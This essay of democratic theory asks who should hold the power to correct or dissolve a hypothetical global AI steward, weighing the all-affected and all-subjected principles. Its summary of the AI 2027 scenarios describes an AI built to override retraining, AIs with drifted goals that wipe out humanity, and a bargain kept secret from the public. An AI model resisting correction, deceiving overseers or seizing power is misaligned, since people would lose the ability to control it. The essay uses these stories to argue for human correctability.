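# Who should have a say in correcting a global AI steward: the all-affected and all-subjected principles

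## A global AI steward and the problem of who may correct it

A global AI steward is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that makes or enforces binding decisions for the whole world on at least some matters. A superintelligent AI is one far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A steward might ration water from rivers that cross borders, allocate scarce medicines, or police an arms treaty. No such system exists. If one did, and humans had kept the power to change its instructions or end its rule, particular people would have to hold that power, and it is far from obvious who they should be.

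Who may correct a global AI steward is a question for democratic theory, the part of political philosophy concerned with who may make collective decisions and how. Theorists call the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the *demos*, and the difficulty of saying who belongs to it the *boundary problem*. They have mostly studied this problem in ordinary states, asking, for example, whether resident foreigners should vote or who should decide on a secession. A global steward makes the problem harder because its rulings could reach everyone on Earth while only a few governments had the power to correct it.

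### Correction, dissolution and keys

A *correction* is a human decision that changes the steward's goals, rules or remit, or pauses it, while leaving it in place. A *dissolution* ends its authority permanently. The main practical difference is whether a mistake can be fixed. If the people in charge change the steward's water rules and the harvest fails, they can change the rules again. If they dissolve the steward and regret it, they no longer have a steward to instruct, and some other authority or whoever lives upstream will have to divide the river's water.

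A *key* is a share of both the legal and the technical power to correct or dissolve the steward. A government that has a treaty right to change the rules but cannot implement the change in the machines does not hold a key, because it can only ask others to make the change. A technician who can shut off the electricity but has no right to do so does not hold one either. A state that holds a key is a *key state*, and a state that holds none is a *keyless state*.

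The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, describes something close to a steward in one ending of its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A superintelligent American AI and its Chinese rival negotiate a peace treaty between their countries and design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Its primary imperative is to enforce the treaty, and this takes precedence over any later order or attempt at retraining. Both countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Once a large majority of the chips on each side run it, neither country can attack the other without first winning a civil war at home.

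Washington and Beijing might keep every legal right to amend their treaty, but neither can reprogram Consensus-1, the AI that enforces it. If either could, the other would have no reason to rely on it. The scenario's other ending shows the danger of this design. Both governments in *AI 2027* believe that Consensus-1 wants America and China to flourish, along with everyone else. It is actually a compromise between two AIs whose goals had drifted from anything their makers intended, and within about a year it wipes out humanity. These events are invented, and *AI 2027* describes itself as a forecast that does not endorse many of the actions in it. Still, the story makes it fairly clear why people need to be able to correct such a system. It also suggests a middle course that the two governments never try, which is to let Consensus-1 be reprogrammed only when both agree. Neither could then cheat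 by changing it alone, but they could still fix an error together.

A sequel from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes something closer to a global steward. This time three AIs design Consensus-1, and by the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces a speed limit on AI development. The United States, China and a handful of other countries with enough computing power sign the treaty. People in other countries live under a limit that their governments had no part in setting. Consensus-1 also enforces a secret bargain that divides outer space among the AIs. The only humans who know of the bargain are at the highest levels of the US government.

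### Governance of AI and governance by AI

*On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* (Erman and Furendal, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "AI governance". Governance *of* AI means regulating and steering the technology, as the European Union does with its AI Act. Governance *by* AI means that institutions use AI systems to govern, as when a public authority automates its decisions about welfare benefits.

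A steward's rulings are an almost pure case of governance by AI, while turning a key is governance of AI. The distinction matters because success at one does not settle questions about the other. If the steward rations water better than any ministry ever did, the key holders have a good reason to leave it alone, but its success has no bearing on whether they are the right people to make that choice.

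Erman and Furendal then ask what would make either sort of governance legitimate, and their answer depends on where a body gets its right to rule. Citizens directly empower an *authorized* entity, such as a parliament, by voting for it. A *mandated* entity, such as a government agency, gets its power by delegation from an authorized one, and can delegate some of it further. A "chain of legitimacy" then runs from the people to front-line officials, as long as each link holds. On this view, the EU's AI rules have a source of legitimacy that Microsoft's internal guidelines lack, even if the two texts are similar, because citizens can trace only the EU's rules back to a vote.

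They allow that an AI system might become a mandated entity, but deny that it could be an authorized one, the ultimate source of political authority, even if it made better decisions than people do. Democracy in their view is partly an ideal of self-determination, so the people who have to live under a set of rules must settle the goals behind them together, as equals. They also consider the objection that voters could authorize an AI to decide for them, as they authorize members of parliament. They reply that this assumes the agenda is already set, and that citizens may not hand over the task of setting it.

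If that is right, a steward can have at most a mandate, and only while humans hold the keys. An AI whose goals no human can revise has taken control of the agenda, whatever the founding treaty calls it. But the steward doesn't fit well into the category of mandated entities. Erman and Furendal describe these entities as making *non-coercive* administrative decisions, and a steward that shuts sluice gates on unwilling farmers is coercing them. Either some human body has to set the coercive rules and leave the steward only to apply them, or the theory has to be broadened to let mandated entities make coercive decisions.

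If only a few states hold keys, the chain of control starts with their citizens and runs through their governments, which use the keys to correct the steward. A farmer in a state without a key has no place in that chain, even though the gates still close on her field.

In the same short essay, Erman and Furendal give two different answers about whom the chain has to reach. In one place, the people a decision *affects* must have had the chance to take part in making it; in another, it is the people who must *comply* with the rules. The difference seldom matters much for a national parliament, since most people affected by a tax law also have to obey it. With a global steward, the two groups could differ by millions of people. Erman and Furendal's later work leans toward the first answer. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal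 (2025) reason that AI affects everyone and so should arguably be under democratic control, though they add that who should have a say depends on why one values democracy. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) again call for structures through which the people AI affects can influence its regulation.

### Four kinds of standing

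"Having a say" is a loose expression, and a good deal of disagreement about who should have one may really be disagreement about what it would amount to. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, point out that voting is only the most familiar way of having influence. A person may instead have standing to speak before a council, or the law may oblige the decision-makers to review how their choice would affect her, even if she never appears. For a steward it is useful to separate four kinds of *standing*, that is, of recognised claims to take part in a decision about it:

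- A **vote** counts toward the outcome, along with everyone else's. Its holder can lose.
- A **veto** lets its holder stop a decision alone. It cannot bring one about.
- A **right to be heard** obliges the people who decide to listen first, and in stronger versions to give reasons for what they then do.
- A **right to demand that the question be put** obliges them to decide, one way or the other. A citizens' initiative, in which enough signatures force a referendum, works like this.

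A veto over corrections would leave the steward running under its old instructions, just as a legislative veto leaves the old law in place, so it would protect whoever is already content with those instructions. A switch that let any one state pause the steward would be a veto over the steward's rule instead of over changes to it. People who say that a country should "have a veto" over a superintelligence could mean either, though the first keeps the steward running and the second pauses it.

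Voting rules can also give groups of states a veto that no member holds alone. Suppose nine states each hold one key, and a correction needs *k* keys. Any 10 − *k* states can then block it. Under unanimity (*k* = 9), each state has a veto. If six keys suffice, blocking takes four states, and under a bare majority of five, it takes five.

If pausing the steward takes the agreement of six states and restarting it also takes six, four states can keep it off for as long as they like. A pause that the others cannot lift is hard to distinguish from a dissolution, so a pause probably needs an expiry date or a rule that makes restarting easier than stopping.

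The right to demand that a question be put to a vote may not be the weakest of the four, although it looks that way. A steward goes on ruling until somebody intervenes, so if only key states can propose a correction, a country without a key may never get a vote on a ruinous water quota. Fung and Gray note that explicit decisions always take place against an agenda that makes some options more available than others, and that several contributors to the volume they introduce want democratic influence to extend to that background power as well. A country without a key that could force a vote among the nine key states would still have no vote of its own, but those states could only refuse the correction openly.

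Who has a say can also depend on the decision. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee to control the leading American AI and offers the closest US allies seats with limited voting rights. Only American members vote on most day-to-day matters, but allies also vote on a specified set of high-stakes decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage in a global conflict.

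### A vote on who votes

Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, stated the boundary problem in 1956: "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the problem in 1983, and it usually takes the form of a regress.

Suppose a group of voters, D₁, is about to decide whether to pause the steward. Somebody objects that D₁ is the wrong group, perhaps because it contains only citizens of key states. A democrat will want to settle the objection by a vote, so a second group, D₂, votes on who belongs in D₁. But someone may object to the membership of D₂ too. A third group must then vote on who belongs in D₂, and so on without end. Wherever the series stops, someone has picked the last group of voters without a vote.

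The problem of deciding who gets a say also arises in practice. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius describes the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland, which was put to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by the government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote across the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps only in Northern Ireland. An Irish nationalist would have considered those boundaries arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, but another referendum could hardly have settled their disagreement, because they disagreed about who should vote.

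Whelan concluded that democracy is a method by which a group governs itself, so it presupposes the group and cannot settle who is in it. He thought that admitting this might moderate some of the larger claims people make in democracy's name.

The first to control a steward would be in this position. They would most likely be whichever governments had the chips, the engineers or the bargaining power when it was built, and no electorate would have chosen them for the task. The committee that controls the AIs in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* faces this difficulty when its members wonder whether they could rewrite the AI's instructions to balance everyone's interests equally. They ask whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, and mostly avoid answering. An opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee, which would give more people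 a say, but only the representatives of a single country.

A global referendum to choose the key holders might well be fairer than a deal among governments, but it would not end the regress. Before the vote, somebody would have to decide whether to count votes by person or by country, how old voters had to be, and whether people without papers could register.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think the regress worries people more than it should. They break it into two claims. The first is that a decision is democratic only if a democratic vote adopted the rules behind it, including the rule about who votes, another democratic vote adopted the rules for that vote, and so on. The second is that an infinite series of such votes is impossible. Together, the claims imply that democratic decisions are impossible. Since the second claim is plainly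 true, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject the first.

Their main example is a monarch who has to resign and, just before leaving, sets a rule that gives everyone a fair and equal chance to argue and vote. The people then deliberate and reach a unanimous decision. They never voted to approve the rule, and might even have rejected it if asked, but the decision still looks democratic. They add that every existing democracy goes back to some undemocratic founding act, so anyone who thinks a decision is democratic only if its rules were adopted democratically must also give up the common belief that we ought to decide at least some things democratically. They conclude that a decision need not be democratic "all the way down".

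This seems right, and it partly defends the first key holders. The fact that no electorate appointed them does not alone make everything that follows illegitimate. But the monarch in the example hands power to *the people*, and everyone gets an equal chance to take part, so we are already assuming that the right group received it. Had the monarch resigned in favour of nine families, the result would have been an oligarchy, however fairly the nine voted among themselves. Someone in a state without a key has a similar complaint. She can accept that every founding has to start somewhere and still ask why this one excluded her.

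Answering her requires a standard that does not itself come from a vote. David Miller, whom Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson quote, replied to Whelan that democratic theory includes both a voting procedure and the values that justify using it, such as political equality, and that those values may bear on who belongs. Arrhenius similarly distinguishes democracy as a method for reaching decisions from democracy as an ideal, for instance an ideal of how to distribute power fairly. We can use the ideal to judge a choice of voters much as we can use it to judge a choice of voting system. In the chapter *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Valentini goes further and doubts that democracy is an ultimate value at all. It may be a family of decision-making systems that other values justify, in which case those values would have to determine who belongs.

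Three standards come up most often. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. The *affinity* view gives a say to those who already form a people through a shared nationality, culture or history. The affinity view is the least useful here, because the people who live under a global steward's rulings have no common nationality.

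### Nine states, four decisions, four people

Suppose that nine states hold keys, a number that comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where nine democracies found a joint project to build advanced AI. Four decisions come before them:

- (a) to change how the steward rations water in one river basin;
- (b) to change its worldwide rule for allocating medicines;
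- (c) to pause it;
- (d) to dissolve it.

The water ruling matters enormously to the people who drink from the river or farm beside it, and very little to most others. The medicine rule covers the whole world, but its effects are uneven. A patient who needs a scarce drug this month has far more at stake than a healthy twenty-year-old. A pause suspends every ruling at once, including those on water and medicines, but leaves the key states able to restore them all, which a dissolution does not.

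Four people ask for a say. The first is a citizen of a key state. She helps elect a government that holds a key, so she already has a small, indirect share in all four decisions, including those that hardly concern her. The second lives in a keyless democracy. He can vote his government out of office, but the most it can do for him is plead with the nine key states. The third comes from a keyless autocracy. She has a worse problem, because if the nine gave her state a key, her ruler would gain the vote. The fourth is stateless, meaning that no country recognises him as a citizen, so he would still have no say if every government on Earth were given a key. If he lives beside the river in (a), he may have more at stake in that decision than anyone in the nine key states.

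## The all-affected principle

The law code of the Roman emperor Justinian contains the maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces it to private law and notes that democratic theorists took it up only in recent decades. Taken literally, the maxim gives everyone affected by a decision a veto over it. Every correction to a global AI steward would then need the approval of all eight billion people, so in practice its original instructions would never change.

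The modern version is less demanding. In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and he saw it in slogans like "No taxation without representation". But as Fung and Gray recount, he noticed problems with it almost immediately. Three people in one city might have the same stake in its schools but different stakes in its zoning rules, so perhaps they should not all vote on both. People who pay more tax might claim more influence. And a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

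Dahl's friend was in much the same position as a citizen of a state without a key. But Americans could at least tell him that their government was set up to govern Americans and affected him only as a by-product. The nine states with keys could not say this, because the steward is meant to govern people in other states too.

Dahl wrote about participating in a *government*, whereas later theorists mostly apply the principle to one decision at a time, and most of the debate concerns that reading. If the steward and its key holders count as a single government, anyone affected by any of its rulings could claim a say in all four decisions, even the one about a river on another continent. If the principle applies to each decision separately, the people who live off the river should have most of the say about it.

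### What it takes to be affected

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, state the principle with an "if and only if", so it excludes the unaffected as well as including the affected. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that the principle must exclude the unaffected because it rests on the value of self-rule. A thousand affected people do not rule themselves if a million unaffected people can outvote them.

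Who gets a say depends partly on how certain the effect must be. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant that Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled its location and upkeep through their parliament, while the Danes had hardly any influence, although they would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. If the principle covers only people whom a decision *actually* affects, a Dane worried about an accident has no claim until the reactor fails, when it is too late for a say to help her. If it covers people whom the decision will *probably* affect, her claim depends on the odds of an accident, which are low for a well-run reactor. She clearly has a claim from the start only if the principle covers everyone whom the decision might *possibly* affect.

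Versions of the principle also differ over which interests count. The widest accept any interest, so a shopper who pays a cent more for rice because of a new water quota has a claim to a say. Warren restricts the principle to essential interests and names two. *Self-development* means acquiring the capabilities a person needs to realise her potential, and *self-determination* means being able to govern her own life and to help decide the conditions she shares with others. Food, shelter, education and security bear on these interests, but failing to get a seat at a new film does not.

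Having a say is different from having one's interests considered, and the gap is very wide in the case of a superintelligence. A well-meaning steward might consider everyone's interests more carefully than any parliament ever has, without consulting a single human being. Lagerspetz distinguishes the two by authorisation, so that someone who speaks for a person's interests gives her a form of participation only if she could appoint that speaker. A duty to consider everyone's interests is well worth having, but it doesn't determine who should have the power to correct the steward, since nine governments, one government or the steward itself could all fulfil it.

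### Goodin's argument for including everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argued that the principle, followed consistently, leads to a worldwide electorate. Put as a series of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Whom the decision affects depends on which option wins.
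3. Which option wins depends on who votes.
4. So we cannot choose the voters by asking whom the decision will actually affect. We would need the result in order to find the voters, and the voters in order to get the result.
5. The principle must therefore cover everyone whom any option might affect. Since the list of options depends on who draws it up, it must cover options on every possible list.
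6. A dollar or an hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to almost any other, so nearly every decision has some possible option that affects nearly everyone.

Goodin concluded that we should, at least in principle, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He granted that this might be wildly impractical, in which case we should look for the arrangement that comes closest.

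The circle in steps 2 to 4 is real, and a small example suggests that the problem may be worse than a circle. Suppose a growing city needs more water, and the key states will take it either from farmers upstream or from fishing villages in the river's delta. The city has no preference. If the city and the farmers vote, they will take the water from the villages, so the decision will affect the villagers, who had no vote, and not the farmers, who did. If the city and the villages vote, they will take it from the farmers instead. In both cases, the decision shows that the wrong electorate made it. If all three groups vote, the electorate will still include one group that the decision does not affect.

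This problem arises from asking who ends up better or worse off than before. Arrhenius avoids it by asking whether a person would be better or worse off under one option than under another. In his example, one policy gives group X ten units of benefit and makes group Y ten units worse off, while the other gives X five and leaves Y where it was. Y has ten units at stake whichever policy wins, so we can tell before anybody votes that Y belongs in the electorate. The farmers and the villagers both belong in their electorate for the same reason, but people on other continents don't, because the two options are much the same for them.

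That solves the circularity if the list of options is fair. Suppose the key states offer two proposals that both drain the delta and differ only in which city gets the water. The villagers lose ten units either way, more than anyone else. Yet by Arrhenius's test they have no claim to vote, because they have nothing at stake *between* the options. Goodin's clause about possible agendas guards against this trick. He kept the clause in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011), where he restated the principle to cover those who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda".

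The trick can be stopped without giving the whole world a say. One way is to keep "leave the rule as it is" on every ballot. Another is to treat drafting the ballot as a separate decision and apply Arrhenius's test to it. Either would give the villagers a say. How many other people would also get one depends on what the key holders could have put on the ballot. If a treaty limits the steward to sharing out rivers, few possible ballots would make much difference to somebody who lives far from a river. If the key holders can instruct the steward to do anything, many more ballots would, and Goodin's conclusion comes much closer to being true. A narrow remit therefore reduces the number of people with a claim to control the steward, which is worth considering when writing the remit.

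The step about dollars and hours is weaker. It shows that some conceivable use of the money would have helped a herder on the far side of the world, but not that the herder had a serious prospect of benefiting. Arrhenius allows that we might count such chances, but he would then scale people's influence to the odds, which would leave most people with almost no influence over most decisions.

### Can an electorate be too large?

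Goodin also argues that such a wide electorate would do no harm, whereas leaving people out would. If people vote purely on their interests, those with no interest in the matter will vote at random and their votes will cancel out, so the people with something at stake will decide.

Lagerspetz tests this with a thousand people affected by a decision and a million unaffected. Even on Goodin's assumption, the votes of the unaffected do not reliably cancel out. If a million people vote by coin toss, the gap between the two sides is typically about a thousand, the square root of a million. A thousand affected people who all voted the same way would still lose roughly one time in six.

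The more outsiders vote, the more any bias in their votes outweighs chance. Suppose 50 million adults live in the river basin and five billion elsewhere also vote. If the outsiders voted at random, the gap between the two sides would typically be only about 70,000 votes, which the basin could easily overcome. But if they lean even slightly, by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, their margin is 50 million, enough to cancel a unanimous vote in the basin. Lagerspetz thinks such leanings are normal, since people vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, and preferences about how others should live. He adds that people with no interest at all in a question would stay at home. Goodin himself concedes that there is cause for concern where the votes of the unaffected are not random. That concession seems to undermine most of the argument, since everyone has opinions about some other country.

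### The principle applied to the four decisions

The table applies four versions of the principle to the decisions facing the nine key states. The first version compares people's lives after the vote with their lives before it, while the other three compare the options with each other.

| Who has a claim? | (a) River quota | (b) Medicine rule | (c) Pause | (d) Dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whom the vote actually leaves better or worse off than before | Those whose water changes; known only after the vote | Patients whose supply changes; known only after the vote | Everyone if it passes, nobody if it fails | Everyone if it passes, nobody if it fails |
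| People with any interest at stake between the options | Those who live off the river and, slightly, those who buy its crops | Everyone who might need a rationed drug | Everyone | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| People with an essential interest at stake | Those who depend on the river for water, food or a living | Present patients and, less urgently, everyone else | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
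| People whom some option on some possible agenda would affect | Nearly everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

Goodin's circle causes little trouble for the cases in the last two columns. A proposal to pause the steward has two possible outcomes, and both affect everyone who lives under its rulings, so we can tell who should vote without knowing which will win. The same is nearly true of the medicine rule, but for a different reason. Which patients lose out depends on which new rule wins, but hardly anyone can say today which drug they will need in ten years, so nearly everyone has a reason to care about all the options.

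The all-affected principle is easy to apply to ending the steward's rule altogether, but hard to apply to one of the steward's most ordinary rulings, such as the one on the river's water. Who loses water depends on the outcome, and whoever drafts the options can change how many people have something at stake. Even after the options are fixed, somebody has to decide whether a family that buys the basin's rice belongs in the electorate with a family that grows it.

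The first row of the table also seems to imply that a failed vote to pause affects nobody. Suppose the steward's medicine rule wrongly denies a patient her drug, the nine key states vote down a correction, and she dies. The vote changed nothing about her treatment, so under a test that counts only changes, it did not affect her, which is absurd. Lagerspetz traces the problem to the usual philosophical accounts of causation, in which something that fails to happen cannot be a link in a causal chain. Comparing the outcomes of the two options avoids this problem, because she would have lived if the correction had passed.

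She would still have died if the key states had never held a vote. Leaving the steward alone is also a choice that affects everyone it governs, so people have a claim to a say even before anyone proposes anything. This is another reason to let states without keys force a vote.

Fung and Gray describe what may happen when people have no such channel. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Governments in the harmed regions cannot vote on the project, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers.

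### Nozick's suitors and individual rights

In 1974 the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued against the idea that people have a right to a say in whatever importantly affects their lives. He imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will greatly affect all four men, and anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but she and the four men obviously should not vote on whom she marries.

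Arrhenius replies that a say need not be a vote and need not be equal. The woman's interest in choosing her own husband is so basic that she should have a veto. The suitors may plead their case and send flowers and poems, and she may tell them to stop. Warren answers that democracy exists to protect people's ability to govern their own lives, so a vote that took this choice from her would defeat that purpose.

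Goodin's opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) suggests a simpler reply. The all-affected principle determines who should vote on the matters that ought to go to a vote, but not which matters those are. A separate principle of limited government keeps public decisions out of private life, and a principle of decentralisation leaves to local bodies whatever they can do best. On this view, the steward may offer a patient a scarce drug, but the nine key states and a worldwide electorate should have no say in whether she takes it. Decentralisation would likewise leave most questions about the river to the people of the basin. This makes Goodin's worldwide electorate much less alarming, but it also means that other principles now set most of the boundaries, which is close to Lagerspetz's complaint.

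A key state might compare itself to the bride and argue that the choice is its own because the machines are on its soil. Warren rejects this analogy between persons and states. Individuals are what matter morally in a democracy, and a state's independence is valuable for what it does for them, so it doesn't entitle the state's members to act at everyone else's expense. Another of Nozick's examples fits the steward better. Thidwick, a moose in a children's book, has a crowd of animals living in his antlers, and Nozick asks whether he must obey their vote against crossing a lake to better grazing. Arrhenius doesn't find the idea so strange. Suppose the animals are mentally competent and the crossing is a matter of life and death for them, while Thidwick merely wants greener grass. Arrhenius thinks they should then have a vote, and perhaps a veto. If nine states grew tired of a steward that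 billions of people relied on for water and medicine, those people could make a similar claim to a say in whether to dissolve it.

### Vagueness

The all-affected principle is vague because "affected" can mean almost anything. Arrhenius admits that it needs an index of which effects count and how much influence each should give those affected. Ordinary measures of wellbeing can't serve as this index, because a man may be so disgusted by his neighbour's reading habits that his wellbeing suffers, and he still shouldn't have any power over what she reads. Animals or AI systems may also have interests, which an index written for human voters would miss.

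Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, objects that arguments for global democracy that start from the principle do not specify what is supposed to be wrong with being affected. If the steward buys pumps from one factory, a rival factory loses business, but it is hard to see how anyone has wronged its owners. Villagers are wronged, however, if the steward cuts off their drinking water without hearing them. Warren's two essential interests separate these cases fairly well, but they raise a new dispute over what is essential. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle will fit every case.

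Arrhenius treats settling the index as a matter of getting the theory right, and points out that no utilitarian would put the nature of wellbeing to a vote. That is a fair reply in a philosophical debate, but a working constitution for the steward would need a definition that officials could apply, and people with a lot to lose would dispute it. In a footnote, Arrhenius suggests that everyone might vote once on what counts as being relevantly affected, with the result used in all later decisions. He accepts that such a vote is impossible in practice and offers it as an ideal to approximate.

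### Unworkability

Dahl and Whelan noticed that the principle seems to require a new electorate for every decision. Goodin's version would need only one worldwide electorate, but having the whole world vote on everything is hardly more workable. Arrhenius treats the principle as an ideal rather than a method, and replies that we can still use it to rank workable procedures, just as we can tell tall people from short ones without exact measurements.

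Lagerspetz doubts that Goodin's ideal can rank the alternatives when it can't be met. If the whole world can't vote on the river, the next best electorate could be the citizens of the nine key states, who might number a billion, or the 50 million people in the basin. If the goal is to get as close as possible to including everyone, the larger group should vote, and people who have never seen the river would decide instead of those who drink from it. The objection is much weaker against a version of the principle based on what people have at stake, because that version clearly favors the people in the basin.

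Warren has the most practical answer. He argues that the principle looks absurd only if we assume that every effect earns an equal vote, and that governments already use a version limited to essential interests, with forms of influence other than voting. Irrigation districts and school districts each handle a single issue for the people it concerns. Schools have parents' associations, and Vancouver's public health authority sets up groups of patients, such as people with complicated diabetes, to help define its work. By the same reasoning, a river council could have standing in decision (a) and a patients' body in decision (b), without a world election on either.

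Warren's remedy has two limits when applied to a steward. Much of what he describes is consultation, in which officials listen and then decide, and he acknowledges that it often favours well-organised groups. The remedy also relies on people being free to speak, organise and sue, which he says requires a working liberal democracy in almost all cases. The citizen of the keyless democracy has those freedoms, but the woman under an autocrat does not, and the stateless man may have no court that will hear him. The people who start in the weakest position would gain the least from the remedy unless the steward's constitution guaranteed their standing.

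Lagerspetz defends a more modest principle. If a decision significantly affects a person's life, she has at least a presumptive right to be heard, which might include a right to information, to appeal or to demand reconsideration. An *equal vote* needs a further reason, which he finds in citizenship. A state makes its decisions in the name of all its citizens, so those decisions concern them all equally, even when they change the lives of only a few. A steward has no citizens in that sense. But Lagerspetz also allows that global institutions with coercive powers may need democratic elements to prevent misuse, so his argument does not leave the key states unconstrained.

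### Outsiders and AI companies

Campaigns to "democratise AI" raise a similar question by asking companies to let the public help design AI products or sit on the bodies that oversee them. Since a widely used product affects people all over the world, the all-affected principle would seem to give nearly everyone a say, including those who use the product entirely by choice.

There is a reasonable case for giving outsiders a smaller role than employees. Employees share a working culture, which may help them deliberate together instead of pressing private interests. They also take orders from managers and may have to risk their jobs to refuse. Outsiders can still learn about AI without an equal vote in a company, and the company can still use their ideas. On this view, being affected entitles a person to a modest hearing, and the public keeps its real control through democratic states that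 regulate the firms.

Little of this carries over to a steward. The citizens of nine key states share no workplace or culture that sets them apart from the rest of humanity. Most of them know no more about AI than people elsewhere do, so an argument from competence would favour engineers from any country, and mainly on how to carry out a correction safely. No democratic state stands above the steward to regulate it on behalf of people who have no key. The point about orders now supports giving outsiders a say. A customer can stop using a chatbot, but a farmer in a keyless state cannot opt out of the steward's water rules, and if she opens the gates herself, the steward will close them again.

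## The all-subjected principle

A farmer whose gates the steward has closed has a complaint that a shopper paying more for rice does not, because the farmer has to obey the steward's rule. Under the all-subjected principle, having to obey the rule gives the farmer a claim to a say. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (Andrić 2020) defines the basic version of the principle, in which people who are not subject to a decision have no such claim.

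*Should Irregular Immigrants Be (Rapidly) Enfranchised?* illustrates how this principle differs from the all-affected principle. Suppose Germany requires its factories to build chimneys tall enough to carry their smoke to Scandinavia. The law affects Scandinavians but binds only the factories, so Scandinavians have a claim to a say under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle.

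The all-subjected principle is based on the ideal of self-government, in which the people who make the rules are also the people who have to follow them. In a paper in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), Goodin and Arrhenius connect this ideal to Rousseau's and Kant's view that autonomous people must give laws to themselves. They add that many supporters find the principle more realistic than the all-affected principle, because it seems to give votes to roughly the people who already have them.

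### Three senses of subjection

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* distinguishes two senses of "subjected". In the *coercion* sense, a person is subjected if someone forces her to act by threatening sanctions. In the *command* sense, she is subjected if someone with effective authority gives her orders. A broader *legal-system* sense covers everyone who lives under a body of law, even if a particular law requires nothing of them.

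In an ordinary state these senses mostly pick out the same people, but a person can be subjected in one sense and not in another. A highway robber coerces his victim without laying down any rule about how travellers should behave. Swedish law forbids jaywalking but sets no fine for it, so it commands pedestrians without threatening them. A Bavarian who has never made a sausage still lives under the legal system that regulates sausage-making.

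### Abizadeh and Miller on borders

The best-known argument from the coercion sense concerns immigration. In 2008 the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that foreigners have a right to a say in a state's border controls. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Autonomy requires independence from the will of others, and coercion takes that independence away.
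2. A state that coerces people must therefore justify its power to all of them democratically, by letting them take part.
3. Border laws coerce foreigners as well as citizens.

It follows that no state may settle its border laws alone, however rich or poor it is and however just those laws are.

Abizadeh's third step includes foreigners who never go near the border, whom he compares to prisoners. Guards coerce a prisoner they drag back to his cell, but they also coerce one who stays put out of fear, one who escapes, and one who enjoys prison and never thinks of leaving. In the same way, he argues, American border law coerces a Zambian who has never considered moving to the United States.

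In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, Miller (2010) replied that border controls prevent people from doing something rather than coerce them. Coercion makes a person do a particular thing, while prevention stops her from doing one thing and leaves her other options open. If those options are good enough, she keeps her autonomy and has no democratic claim. One of his examples is a Scottish landowner who posts armed guards on a remote island. The guards prevent the rest of humanity from landing, but it seems odd to say they coerce the rest of humanity.

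If Miller is right, many of the steward's rulings might give nobody a claim to a say. "Do not open this gate in August" rules out one action and leaves the farmer free to do almost anything else. Miller would allow her a claim only if losing the water left her without decent options.

Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answered that laws against murder are preventive too. If prevention needs no democratic justification, a large share of any state's laws need none. He also imagined Jane credibly threatening to kill Peter if he eats at a certain Thai restaurant. Peter can eat anywhere else, but the threat itself plainly coerces him, even if he gives in and Jane never carries it out.

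Abizadeh seems to win this exchange, and even James, who rejects his conclusion about borders, agrees that preventive laws coerce. James objects instead to the claim that all outsiders are "subject to" this coercion. He lives in a town with a maximum-security prison, where guards would search him if he tried to enter, but he argues that the prison does not coerce him until then. Likewise, he thinks American border guards do not coerce a Zambian who has no plans to go to America. This is probably the weakest point in Abizadeh's argument, because a threat that hardly affects a person's life is little reason to give them a vote. James adds that coercion requires democratic legitimation only when people are under it involuntarily and indefinitely. Inoue (2024), in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*, thinks the conclusion about borders can be defended, but not in the way Abizadeh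 defends it.

Neither of James's objections helps the nine key states much, because nobody can simply pass by a global steward. The farmer was born under its rules and cannot opt out, so she will live under them until somebody changes them. She is much more like a citizen under domestic law than a foreigner outside a border, so even someone who rejects Abizadeh's view of immigration could accept her claim.

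Valentini raises a different doubt with the example of a stranger who tries to force his way into her flat. The police may keep him out, and it would be absurd to require that he first have a say in her decision. Abizadeh answers a similar example from Miller by distinguishing between making a law and applying it. The police don't need a vote each time they remove a trespasser, but the people they may remove have a claim to a say in the law of trespass. By the same reasoning, the steward doesn't need a referendum to close a gate, but the water rule behind the closure does need democratic approval.

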